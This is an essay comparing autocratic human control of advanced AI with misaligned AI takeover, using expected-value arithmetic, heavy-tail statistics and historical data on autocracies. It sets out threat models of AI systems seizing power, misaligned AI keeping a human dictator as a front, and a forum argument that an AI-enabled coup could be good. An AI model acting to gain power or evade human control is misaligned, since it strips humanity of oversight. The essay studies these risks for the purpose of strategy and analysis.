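# Should the worst plausible dictatorships decide whether autocratic control of AI is better or worse than misaligned AI?

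## What is being compared, and on what scale?

People who study the dangers of advanced AI worry about two ways humanity could lose its say over the future. AI systems might seize control and pursue goals that nobody chose for them, or they might perfectly obey a dictator. Measures against one outcome can make the other more likely, so it matters which is worse. Tom Davidson compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The answer depends heavily on which dictatorship one pictures, because autocracies range from dull one-party bureaucracies to regimes that killed a large share of their own people.

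### The two futures

AI researchers usually call a system "aligned" if it tries to do what its designers or users want (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025, *Misalignment or misuse?*). A system can meet this definition even if what they want is bad. The term "intent-aligned AI" is more explicit, since it means AI that does what its controller wants, whatever that is.

In one future, then, an autocrat controls the world, or much of it, through intent-aligned AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind AI that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual work and has the capacity to dominate humanity. Whoever commands such a system could take over in the open, or covertly, or by manipulating populations until they welcome the new leader. The autocrat need not come from a country that is autocratic today. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP)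 first among the actors he fears, but he also lists democratic governments that turn AI on their own citizens, and AI companies. (Dario Amodei runs one, Anthropic, and calls the admission awkward.)

The other future is a misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals nobody chose for them gain lasting control. The standard argument for expecting this is that power, resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. Even without malice, a system with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to stop humans from interfering, and will do so if it is strong enough. Critics reply that moderate power may serve most goals as well as total power, or that AI may act on a mix of learned habits and not maximise anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer both objections but call the argument credible, not established. Which future is worse is a separate question about what the world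 would be like after each takeover, assuming it happened.

A would-be dictator cannot rule through misaligned AI, because it will not carry out the dictator's plans. Progress on alignment therefore reduces the risk of misaligned AI but makes autocratic control more feasible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first call this a dilemma but conclude that it is a weaker trade-off. How much reducing one risk raises the other depends, in their view, on the alignment technique and the surrounding society. Both outcomes could also happen in turn, if an autocrat took power with obedient AI and later lost it to a misaligned successor system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that dangerous misalignment might be absent from the first very capable systems and appear in stronger later ones.

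### Why the ranking matters

The practical question is how much risk of misalignment a country should accept to stop an autocrat from getting to powerful AI first. Building AI carefully takes time, which a rival can use to catch up. Amodei writes that this care is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that AI may allow "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression", which would make coming second worse.

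A person who thinks the autocrat's victory is the worst thing that could happen will take large gambles to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning about this from the AI strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They fear that reasoning like that of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to the adversary as worse than risking nuclear war, could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

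Amodei does not recommend that gamble. He wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race allows much care. They argue that racing draws time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy, and that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. They add that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right about that, racing itself creates part of the danger it is supposed to avert.

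One commenter on the forum post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggested that a case for racing needs AI that entrenches whoever holds power, a decisive military advantage for the leader, and a rival whose victory would leave the world more authoritarian. The commenter thought that, with carefully chosen probabilities, these add up to "some kind of (I think sloppy!) argument" for racing where coordination is missing. People who expect AI to be very hard to control tend to find the idea absurd, because the winner would be the one to cause the disaster.

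The ranking also matters for technical work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. If human misuse were much worse than misaligned AI, the case for putting alignment ahead of security and good governance would be weaker.

### Kinds of autocracy, and lock-in

An autocracy is a state where voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, army or council constrains the leader, who has to keep the support of colleagues. In a personalist autocracy, one person or a tiny circle decides without real constraint.

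Those two terms describe who holds power, while others describe what the rulers do with it. A totalitarian regime also tries to control belief and private life, where an ordinary autocracy may settle for silence and obedience. A regime is fanatical only if its rulers combine absolute certainty, hatred of an outgroup and readiness to use any violence, so a merely devout or doctrinaire government does not qualify. The categories overlap, and a country can move between them. The Soviet Union was personalist and totalitarian under Stalin. By the 1970s it was still an autocracy, but the party leadership constrained the general secretary.

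Lock-in is the point after which nobody can change a regime or a set of values. Past dictatorships have ended in various ways, including the death of the dictator, and a bad government that falls after thirty years does limited damage to the long-run future. Amodei fears a totalitarian state from which people "can't escape".

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, debate whether human rule would lock in. One holds that all but the very worst human takeovers are more recoverable than most AI takeovers. Another asks why, since superintelligent AI would advise a human who had seized power on how to keep it. The first concedes that such help might even include immortality, but still thinks a human ruler is easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence. Neither offers evidence beyond general plausibility, and it is hard to see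 what evidence there could be, since no past ruler has had such an adviser.

### Expected value and a scale for futures

Nobody knows which future will come about, so we compare the options by their expected value, which we find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a driver who parks without paying might have a one-in-ten chance of a £60 fine. The expected cost is 0.1 × £60, or £6, so buying a £4 ticket is the better policy, even though a driver who doesn't buy one pays nothing on nine days out of ten.

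To apply this to the future of the world, we need to assign numbers to whole futures. Here, 100 is the best attainable future, and 0 is an empty one, with nobody left to enjoy or suffer anything. Negative numbers are for futures that contain more suffering than good.

Gambles define the numbers between 0 and 100. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls the best kind of future "eutopia". It counts eutopia as more than twice as good as another future if it would be worth giving up the certainty of that future for a coin flip that leads either to eutopia or to humanity soon dying out. A future worth exactly 50 is therefore as good as a coin flip between the best future (100) and an empty one (0). Gambles can define values below zero in the same way.

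| Value | What the number means |
|---|---|
| 100 | The best attainable future |
| 50 | As good as a coin flip between the best future and an empty one |
| 10 | As good as a one-in-ten chance of the best future, and otherwise an empty one |
| 0 | An empty future |
| −100 | So bad that a coin flip between this and the best future is no better than an empty one |
| −900 | So bad that even a nine-in-ten chance of the best future only just makes up for a one-in-ten chance of this |

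The scale has a maximum but no minimum. An s-risk, a risk of suffering far beyond anything in history, concerns futures below zero, perhaps very far below. Deciding whether such a future belongs at −50 or −5,000 is as much a moral judgement as a factual one.

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* already uses this kind of arithmetic. It supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if humanity survives, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 100, removing the risk to survival would raise the expected value from 8 to 10, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would raise it from 8 to 80, a gain of 72. Both results depend on the assumed 80% and 10%.

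Any number attached to a dictatorship or an AI takeover is likewise an illustration, useful for seeing what follows from a judgement, and not a measurement. *No Easy Eutopia* grants that some reasonable moral views do not allow quantitative comparisons of value. People who accept the numbers will still score the same future differently. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, written from a fairly utilitarian standpoint, tentatively expects fairly high average welfare under a Chinese-led future but thinks it would miss most of the value available, which suggests a positive number well below 100. The essay acknowledges that this future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

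Commenters in the LessWrong thread differ even more widely. One imagines a Hitler without practical constraints who kills more than 95% of humanity, and regards this as ethically not much different from extinction. Another finds the two "extremely different" because survivors might one day recover, and thinks almost nothing is as bad as extinction except the engineered hells that people who work on s-risk worry about. A third would prefer extinction by AI to rule by humans willing to inflict severe suffering. They disagree about whether the worst human rulers fall above or below zero on the scale.

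These placements can decide policy. Suppose a country that develops AI carefully faces a 30% chance that an autocrat wins and a 10% chance of a misaligned takeover, while hurrying would change those chances to 20% and 15%. Let a misaligned takeover be worth 0, the autocrat's future A, and the remaining outcomes 60. Careful development then has an expected value of 36 + 0.3A, and hurrying has 39 + 0.2A, so hurrying is better only if A is below 30. With the same probabilities, hurrying is 2 points worse than careful development if the autocracy is worth 50, and 8 points better if it is worth −50.

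### Where informed people stand

Davidson ends up "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover", partly because he thinks the humans who seize power are likely to be worse than most and AI seems less prone to sadism and revenge. He hedges this heavily.

Others reach the opposite conclusion. A commenter in the LessWrong thread recalls that the question was a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, during the commenter's time there. The commenter says "various of us" concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation, and also thinks the arguments in Davidson's note favour human takeover, with significant uncertainty. Another commenter expects the two kinds of takeover to have much the same spread of outcomes. Several participants trace the dispute to how hard alignment is, because an AI that took over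 might still have picked up broadly good values if alignment is easy, but there is little reason to hope so if it is hard.

A rough note and one person's memory of conversations are weak evidence about who is right, but they show that the ranking is not obvious, even to people who share most of their background assumptions.

They are also somewhat inconsistent about what they are ranking. Another commenter in the thread complains that the community has given little thought to whether a "typical" future under human control of AI would be good, but then says that the comparison relevant to action is between the "average" human-controlled world and the average AI-controlled one. These can differ, as they do for the driver without a ticket, who pays nothing on a typical day but £6 a day on average. Many discussions of AI and autocracy similarly picture a single regime, often present-day China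 with better technology, and reason from there. Autocracies differ considerably, so the question is whether picking one "typical" autocracy distorts the answer.

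## When does averaging over autocracies give the wrong answer?

The expected value of autocratic control of AI is an average over every autocrat who might end up in control, so averaging over autocracies is valid as long as one averages the right things with the right weights.

People can go wrong in at least four ways when averaging over autocracies. They may judge how good or bad the typical regime would be instead of averaging the values of all the regimes. They may estimate the average from a small sample, which can miss the rare extreme cases that account for much of it. They may give every regime equal weight, including those with no prospect of controlling advanced AI. Or they may use a figure for autocracies in general when they already know which regime is the rival. Some people make the opposite error and treat the value of the worst case as the expected value.

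### Typical regimes and average regimes

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, a paper about pandemics, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) advise, "Never cross a river that is 4 feet deep on average". The average may be accurate, but someone who pictures four feet of water all the way across leaves out the stretch that is nine feet deep. Similarly, someone who judges how good the future would be under a composite autocracy, moderately repressive and with a moderately cruel leader, leaves out the worst regimes. To account for them, one has to value the future under each possible regime and then average those values.

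"Typical" often means the median, the case with half of the others on either side. In 1982 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had a cancer with a median survival of eight months, but he lived for another twenty years. Survival times had a long tail on the favourable side, because nobody can survive for less than zero months, while a few patients survive for years. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, Gould (1985) suspected that most people would conclude from the median that they would probably be dead in eight months.

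The worst autocracies may be further from the typical one than the best are. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise this month but bets on a fall, because a fall would be much larger. Someone can likewise consistently believe that an autocrat's victory would probably turn out better than a misaligned AI takeover but is worse in expectation, because the worst autocracies would be so bad.

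In the LessWrong thread on Forethought's note, one commenter judges that if thieves stole AI from a poorly secured company, the median outcome would be worse than the median AI takeover. That may be right, but it doesn't settle which has the worse expected value, because two distributions can have the same median and very different tails.

### The break-even probability

How likely would the worst regime have to be before it changed the ranking? Let T be the value of a typical autocrat's future, W the value of the worst one, and M the value of a misaligned takeover. If the worst regime has probability *p*, and every other regime is typical, autocratic control has an expected value of

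(1 − *p*)T + *p*W = T − *p*(T − W).

The break-even probability, *p*\*, is the chance of the worst regime at which this equals M. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

*p*\* = (T − M) / (T − W) = (typical − misaligned) / (typical − worst).

The formula applies when M lies between W and T. Outside that range, the value of *p* doesn't affect the ranking. Misaligned AI ranks above autocratic control if it is better than a typical autocrat, and below it if it is worse than the worst autocrat.

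As a base example on the 100-point scale, let a typical autocracy be worth 30 and a misaligned takeover 0.

| Value of the worst regime | Break-even probability | Expected value of autocratic control if the worst regime has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 23% | 28.7 |
| −1,000 | 2.9% | 19.7 |
| −10,000 | 0.3% | −70.3 |

The value of the worst regime matters most, and it is also the number people have the least idea how to estimate. Doubling the value of a typical autocracy to 60, with the worst at −1,000, only moves the break-even probability from 2.9% to 5.7%. Lowering the value of a misaligned takeover to −20 instead moves it to 4.9%. But making the worst regime ten times worse divides the break-even probability by about ten. Two people can therefore agree about ordinary dictatorships and misaligned AI, and still rank the two futures differently because one values the worst regime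 at −100 and the other at −10,000.

Real regimes come in more than two kinds, so T in the formula has to be the average value of all the regimes other than the worst. Using the median would bring back the error that the calculation is meant to avoid.

### Variety alone does no harm

The expected value of autocracy depends on the average value of the futures that possible autocrats would produce, not on how much those futures vary. If half of all possible autocrats would produce a future worth 10 and half a future worth 50, the expected value is 30, and it is still 30 if the two values are −30 and 90. We should not subtract anything extra for risk, because the numbers on this scale are already defined by which gambles are worth taking.

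The expected value is lower than the typical value when bad regimes are further below the typical one than good regimes are above it, or when bad regimes outnumber good ones. The calculation therefore also has to include benevolent autocrats. A ruler who used obedient AI to end poverty and then restored elections might leave the world with a value near 100.

However, no ruler can achieve more than 100. The best autocrat is only 70 points better than a typical one at 30, while a worst case of −1,000 is 1,030 points worse. A 1% chance of the worst autocrat therefore takes about a 15% chance of a perfect one to make up for it. If the worst case is −10,000, nothing can make up for a 1% chance of it, because even if all the other autocrats were perfect, the expected value would be 99 − 100, or −1.

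This asymmetry depends on a moral judgement. Someone who thinks the worst possible future is only about as bad as the best one is good will value it at −100, and will need less than a 2% chance of a perfect autocrat to offset each 1% chance of the worst. That person can rely much more safely on the typical case.

Variety among potential rulers can also matter when some are more likely than others to seize power. Suppose one group contains equal numbers of potential rulers worth 20, 30 and 40, and another contains equal numbers worth −30, 30 and 90. Both groups average 30. But if only the worst third of each group would ever seize power, the actual rulers would be worth 20 in the first group and −30 in the second.

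Davidson uses a version of this argument in Forethought's note. He expects future AI systems to have better values than a randomly chosen human, but he is also less certain what those values will be. So the AI systems that seize power might be worse than the humans who do, despite the better average. But he thinks a takeover is only moderate evidence of bad long-term goals, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and for other people's freedom. Among humans, he thinks the tail of bad values could be "pretty long" and the selection very strong, but a ruler who is already secure and surrounded by abundance has less practical reason to mistreat anyone. Davidson offers no data for these claims, and the argument could favor either side depending on how strong the selection is.

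### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if rare extreme cases supply a large share of the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If the mildest regime does one unit of harm, the chance that a regime does more than *x* units is 1/*x*^α, where the exponent α controls how quickly extreme cases become rare. The median harm is 2^(1/α). The mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

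| Exponent | Median harm | Mean harm | Share of all harm from the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5% |

Reasoning from the median regime understates the expected harm only slightly when the exponent is 3, but by a factor of nearly six when it is 1.1. With an exponent of 1.1, about 93% of regimes do less harm than the mean.

The reason is that severity grows almost as fast as probability shrinks. At an exponent of 1.1, harm above 1,000 units is about one-thirteenth as likely as harm above 100, and harm above 10,000 is one-thirteenth as likely again. Each step multiplies the harm by ten, so it adds about 80% as much to the average as the step before, and the pattern has no natural stopping point. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, which introduces these distributions before applying them to terrorism, calls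 this property "scaling," meaning that large events do not differ in kind from small ones.

Averages can be almost as misleading for other distributions. The lognormal has a milder tail than the Pareto, but in an example from Taleb and colleagues, 85% of cases fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it.

Nobody has shown that the harm done by dictatorships follows a Pareto distribution, let alone the harm that future ones would do with AI. The sizes of wars are a better-studied comparison. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), researchers have often described them with a power law, the family that includes the Pareto, since Lewis Fry Richardson's work in the mid-20th century.

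An obvious objection to using a Pareto distribution is that it has no upper limit, while real harm does. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and even the worst regime controls finite resources. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) addressed this problem in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, using 565 events over two thousand years, mostly wars but also mass violence by a few dictatorships. The smallest events in their data killed about 3,000 people and the world's population was 7.2 billion, so the limit was more than two million times the minimum. No conflict had killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time. Over the range of harm seen so far, data with such a distant limit look almost exactly like data with no limit.

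A limit keeps the mean finite. Cirillo and Taleb used a logarithmic formula to stretch the scale until the limit lay at infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution there, and then converted the result back. They considered events with more than 145,000 deaths, after adjusting for population growth. The sample average was 17.7 million deaths, but the method gave 36.9 million because it allowed for wars larger than any in the record. Their paper *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) describes the general method.

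A limit on harm helps less the higher it is. Cutting off the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 at ten times the minimum harm lowers the mean from 11 to about 2.5, not far above the median. With the cut-off at a thousand times the minimum, the mean is about 5.5, and at a million times it is about 8.2, while the median stays at 1.9. So trusting the typical case requires a reason to think the worst regime is at most a few times as bad as the typical one, not just that no regime can do infinite harm.

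### Estimating the average from a few cases

If the worst cases are rare, a small sample will usually contain none of them or too many. Suppose each autocracy has a 3% chance of being the worst kind, worth −1,000, and is otherwise worth 30. The true expected value is −0.9, so autocratic control is slightly worse than a misaligned takeover worth 0. A researcher who studies 20 autocracies has a 54% chance of seeing none of the worst kind, in which case the sample average is 30. If the sample contains one, the average drops to −21.5, so no sample of 20 can have an average close to −0.9.

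Heavy tails make this much worse. For a bell-shaped distribution, 30 observations give a fairly reliable estimate of the mean. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a one-sided heavy-tailed distribution needs 737 observations for the same reliability at an exponent of 1.5, and about 1.9 million at 1.25. At around 1.13, Taleb and colleagues put the number at 10^14. The review *Forecasting* (2020) similarly warns that for exponents between 1 and 2, reliable forecasts of the average need more data than are often available. Modern history includes hundreds of autocracies, and none of them has controlled AI that outperforms humans at practically everything.

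A long run without disasters is also weak evidence that disasters are impossible, because many ordinary cases cannot rule out a heavy tail. One extreme case is stronger evidence, since it can rule out a thin tail. Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, where a single day in August 2019 revealed a much heavier tail than the earlier data had suggested.

Taleb proposes estimating the exponent first and calculating the mean from it. This uses the moderately bad cases to judge how common the extreme ones are, and it is generally more accurate than the sample average. But it helps little when the exponent is close to 1. An exponent of 1.1 implies a mean of 11, and an exponent of 1.2 implies a mean of 6, so a small error in the estimate can nearly halve or double the answer. The method also assumes that the same pattern continues beyond anything yet observed, which is doubtful if AI changes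 what a dictator can do.

### Which regimes get how much weight

A simple average over past or present autocracies gives each the same weight, but each should be weighted by the chance that a regime of its kind ends up controlling advanced AI. Equal weighting can make autocracy look either too bad or too good. Suppose there are ten autocracies, nine worth 40 and one worth −500. Their simple average is −14. If the terrible regime is poor and isolated, and would win in only 1% of the cases where an autocrat wins, the expected value is 34.6. If it is unusually good at seizing power and would win in 30% of those cases, the expected value is −122.

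Even equal weighting is ambiguous, because a dictatorship that lasts 70 years counts once in a list of regimes but 70 times in a list of country-years. The most destructive regimes may be over-represented in one list and under-represented in the other.

Often we also know something about who the autocrat would be. Gould did not treat himself as a random patient, because his favourable profile made him likely to live longer than the median. Similarly, suppose that 5% of potential autocrats are of the worst kind, worth −1,000, but that a particular rival government has only a 1% chance of being that bad. If typical regimes are still worth 30, the expected value is −21.5 for the whole pool and 19.7 for that rival. A country deciding how hard to race against this rival should use the rival's figure, because the pooled figure would lead it to prefer a misaligned takeover worth 0.

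An estimate for a known rival still has to allow for change, because different people may be in charge when advanced AI arrives, and an institutionalised autocracy can become personalist. It also rests on far fewer cases than an estimate for autocracies in general. A sensible approach is to start from the pooled estimate and adjust it as far as the evidence about the particular regime allows.

Which knowledge is relevant depends on the decision. The commenter who considered stolen AI said the thieves would be people able and willing to infiltrate large companies or the US government. If security is good, a different and, in the commenter's view, much better group is in control. So a company deciding how much to spend on security should consider the likely thieves rather than humans in general. Another commenter argued that alignment research changes the outcome mainly in worlds where people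 only just succeed or only just fail, and that an AI people nearly managed to align may have kept some human values. Comparing the average human-controlled future with the average AI-controlled one doesn't account for this.

### Treating the worst case as certain

In November 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney said that the United States had to respond to even a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping Al Qaeda get a nuclear bomb in the same way as to a certainty. Risk Management's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) uses the remark as an example of how worst-case thinking leads to bad decisions. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticises the same habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and acting as if it were certain.

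In the race example from the previous section, hurrying cut the autocrat's chance of winning from 30% to 20% but raised the risk of a misaligned takeover above 10%. Suppose the worst regime is worth −1,000 and has a 1% chance of arising if an autocrat wins, which gives an autocratic victory an expected value of 19.7. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if the risk of misaligned takeover stays below about 17%. Someone who treats the worst regime as certain, and so values every autocratic victory at −1,000, would hurry even if that risk rose to 80%.

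Philosophers and economists call the general rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case "maximin". The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), argued that it would lead to absurd decisions. Followed strictly, it would stop a person from crossing the road to collect a prize, because a car might hit them. Harsanyi recommended maximising expected utility instead, which gives the worst case weight in proportion to its probability. (Whether a tiny probability should get its full weight is a separate dispute.)

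Taleb and his colleagues are more cautious than Harsanyi. For risks that can spread and threaten survival, such as pandemics, they want "evidence of no harm" before anyone accepts them. That test is useful for deciding whether to wear a mask or close a border, but it doesn't help us rank a dictator with obedient AI against a misaligned AI, because neither could ever pass it.

### Could a coup be good news?

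The arithmetic matters in a dispute about *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson's LessWrong post summarising a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. He argues in a footnote that even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, preventing coups is still valuable to work on because so few people do.

A commenter objected that this doesn't follow, because if a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevents one by ending the race that creates most of the risk, it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". The commenter took "a tenth as bad" to mean losing 10% of the value of the future instead of nearly all of it. On the 100-point scale, a human takeover is then worth 90, an AI takeover 0, and a future with no takeover 100. If the chance of AI takeover without a coup is 30%, the future has an expected value of 70, and a coup that removes that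 risk raises it to 90. The coup looks desirable whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%, and the commenter thought that most people who have considered AI risk at length believe it is.

If 90 is the value of a typical coup rather than the expected value of a coup, it leaves out the worst case. If the worst regime is worth −1,000 and a misaligned takeover is worth 0, the break-even formula gives 90/1,090, so an 8.3% chance of the worst regime removes the coup's whole advantage over a certain AI takeover. But AI takeover is not certain, so the real alternative to a coup is better than 0. If that alternative is worth 70, the coup is worse once the chance of the worst regime exceeds about 1.8%.

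If 90 is the expected value, it already includes the worst case, but it is also a surprisingly strong claim. Even if every other coup led to a perfect future, the chance of a regime at −1,000 could be at most 0.9%. Someone who has a vague sense that human rule would be "a tenth as bad" has probably not checked whether they believe that.

The other replies mostly concern whether a coup would prevent an AI takeover. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that the risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup. The coup would end the AI race within the country, though not necessarily the international one. It would also be evidence that alignment was working, since AI capable of taking over a country would have given power to the person who asked for it.

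The same evidence also weakens the case for the coup. Finnveden argues that anyone attempting one would have to trust the AI, because most humans would oppose the plan and so could not help supervise the AI. A misaligned AI could then easily take power for itself. Successful human coups would therefore happen mainly in worlds where the AI was well aligned and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If the chance of AI takeover in those worlds is 5%, leaving things alone is worth 95, and a coup worth 90 makes matters worse even before we consider the worst dictators. This seems to be the strongest reply to the commenter, because it shows that we cannot credit a coup with removing the overall risk of AI takeover.

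Another participant doubts that a coup would reduce the remaining risk much. International competition might stay reckless, and a misaligned AI might keep using a human leader who had been useful to it during the coup, at least for a while. A world that failed to prevent something as unpopular as a coup had probably also neglected basic alignment work. Finnveden replies that a country with AI good enough for a coup and a big lead over its rivals could probably soon end the international race too, but he concedes that this fails if the race is close. In the example with a 30% risk of AI takeover, a coup worth 90 is no longer an improvement if the risk remaining afterwards is above about 22%.

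If AI systems are certain to take over eventually and are only using a dictator as a front, it is unclear whether to call the event a human takeover or an AI takeover. Finnveden points out that the label makes no practical difference to how much a coup reduces the risk. But it does affect the values used in the calculation, because a dictatorship that soon gives way to misaligned AI should get roughly the value of a misaligned takeover, however mild its human ruler.

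A further reply defends the original post by arguing that most measures against coups also reduce the risk of AI takeover. Audits can find an AI's hidden loyalty to a person as well as its own hidden goals, and good security stops both humans and AI from tampering with future systems. Choosing such measures doesn't require knowing which kind of takeover is worse. The reply's one exception is merging AI development into a single project, which would probably make misalignment less likely and a human takeover more likely, so the ranking matters in that case.

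## How much have autocracies differed in the past?

The typical autocracy is a bad guide to the expected value of autocratic rule only if the worst autocracies are far worse than the rest. The historical records of economic growth and mass killing both bear on whether they are. Economists have measured growth fairly well since the 1950s, but growth is only loosely related to how a ruler treats people. Mass killing is closer to what people fear from a dictator with obedient AI, but historians disagree about the death tolls, and a few events account for most of the deaths.

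### Why concentrated power should widen the spread

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives a reason to expect more varied results where fewer people decide. Its premises are that everyone makes mistakes and that nobody can fully judge people's ability before they hold power.

Sah compares a society to a fortune divided among investment managers who are drawn at random from the same pool and invest independently. The expected return is the same with one manager or 25. But with one manager, the return depends on that person's skill and luck, while with 25, good and bad results partly cancel out. Suppose each manager's return has a standard deviation (a measure of how far results usually lie from their average) of 10 points. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of managers, so with 25 managers the return on the whole fortune has a standard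 deviation of 2 points. A dictatorship is like having one manager. It may get a Lee Kuan Yew, whom many people credit with Singapore's success, or an Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda.

The argument applies when other things are equal. A centralised government might coordinate better or choose its few rulers more carefully, but Sah doubts that either advantage is large. Coordination depends on communication, which is slow and unreliable. Candidates learn to pass whatever test the selectors set, and the tests change more slowly than the abilities a country needs.

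A wider spread can also lower the average. If an economy that falls below some threshold loses access to credit and much of its industry, one bad dictator can hold the country back for decades. Sah adds that bad managers are more likely to choose bad successors, so quality varies more in organisations where a few people make all the appointments.

The assumption that managers act independently is the weak point in applying this to institutionalised autocracies. Members of a ruling council have usually risen through the same party and share its doctrine. If the correlation between any two members' results is 0.5, a council of 25 has a standard deviation of 7.2 points, rather than the 2 points it would have if members were independent. A council therefore offers little protection from a terrible idea that all its members believe, though it can protect a country from one member's private obsessions.

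### Growth over two centuries

*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) has the longest record, covering 184 countries and starting in 1789. In the comparison below, each observation is one country's average annual growth in income per person over one decade.

| Growth over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% a year | 2.4% a year |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
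| Worst tenth of decades | −1.6% a year or lower | 0.1% a year or lower |
| Worst twentieth of decades | −2.7% a year or lower | −0.5% a year or lower |

In one autocratic decade in twenty, income per person fell by at least 2.7% a year, which adds up to a loss of about a quarter over ten years. Between 1950 and 2000, annual growth in the more autocratic countries ranged from nearly −2% in the Democratic Republic of Congo to nearly 6% in Taiwan. Over 50 years, growth of −2% a year would cut average income by almost two-thirds, while growth of 6% a year would multiply it by eighteen. No relatively democratic country's economy shrank over the same half-century.

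Knutsen compares countries with their own past, allowing for income and for worldwide events in each year, because autocracies may have been more common in turbulent decades or in countries that would have been volatile anyway. Moving from democracy to autocracy still raises the chance of a shrinking economy five years later by about 5 percentage points, where the overall chance is 34%. Growth also fluctuates more over the following decade in all four versions of a second test, but in one of the two versions that allow for lasting differences between countries, the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

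Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested Sah's conjecture and found more variable growth under centralised rule, both between countries and within them. Autocracies were more likely to be among both the best and the worst performers. The wider spread remains when researchers leave out rich countries, so it is not simply a feature of poor ones. It is widest among closed autocracies, which have no multiparty elections.

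Economic growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy, a pattern economists sometimes call the "autocratic gamble". The difference is fairly mild. The standard deviation of growth is about one and a half times as large for autocracies, and the median autocratic decade is a reasonable guide to the average one. If autocracies differed only in growth, judging them by a typical one would be a modest error.

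### Are there benevolent autocrats to balance the bad ones?

In the previous section's arithmetic, unusually good autocrats could make up for some of the harm done by the worst. The many economic miracles under autocrats don't by themselves show that some autocrats were unusually good at producing growth, because some would have presided over fast growth by luck even if none had any talent for it.

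Rizio and Skali (2020) used data on political leaders from 1858 to 2010 to test whether chance could explain differences in economic growth under autocrats. Autocrats whose countries grew more slowly than average were significantly more common than chance would predict, but those whose countries grew faster were not.

A ruler may also want growth for selfish reasons, because a larger economy yields more taxes and a stronger army. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) reason that a ruler who cares about the population should also deliver health, education and other public goods. They combine several indicators of these goods and of careful decision-making into a measure of "long-term benevolence" for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019.

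Autocracies are overrepresented at both the high and low ends of economic growth, but only at the low end of this measure. For any score, the share of democracies that reach it is at least as large as the share of autocracies. If some autocrats were exceptionally benevolent and others exceptionally callous, autocracies should be overrepresented at both ends of this measure too. Singapore scores well, so benevolent exceptions are possible, but Millemaci and colleagues conclude that self-interest explains most autocratic growth miracles better than benevolence does.

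Their measure of what governments want is based on what governments achieve, so a well-meaning but incompetent government would score badly. Even so, it weakens a common argument for optimism, which is based on rulers who made their countries rich. Their success shows that they could produce growth, but it is only weak evidence of what they would do with obedient AI once they no longer needed a productive population.

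### The personalist penalty

If concentrated power is the problem, personalist autocracies, in which one person decides, should do worse than institutionalised ones, which have a strong party or council. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Over fifty years, one extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise be.

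Blattman and colleagues track how a country's income changes when its type of regime changes, to find out whether personalist rule causes the difference. They control for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide events. They also control for the country's income in the previous four years, because regimes often change during a slump. Researchers disagree about how to measure personalist rule, so they try six measures of it, in seven pairings with measures of autocracy.

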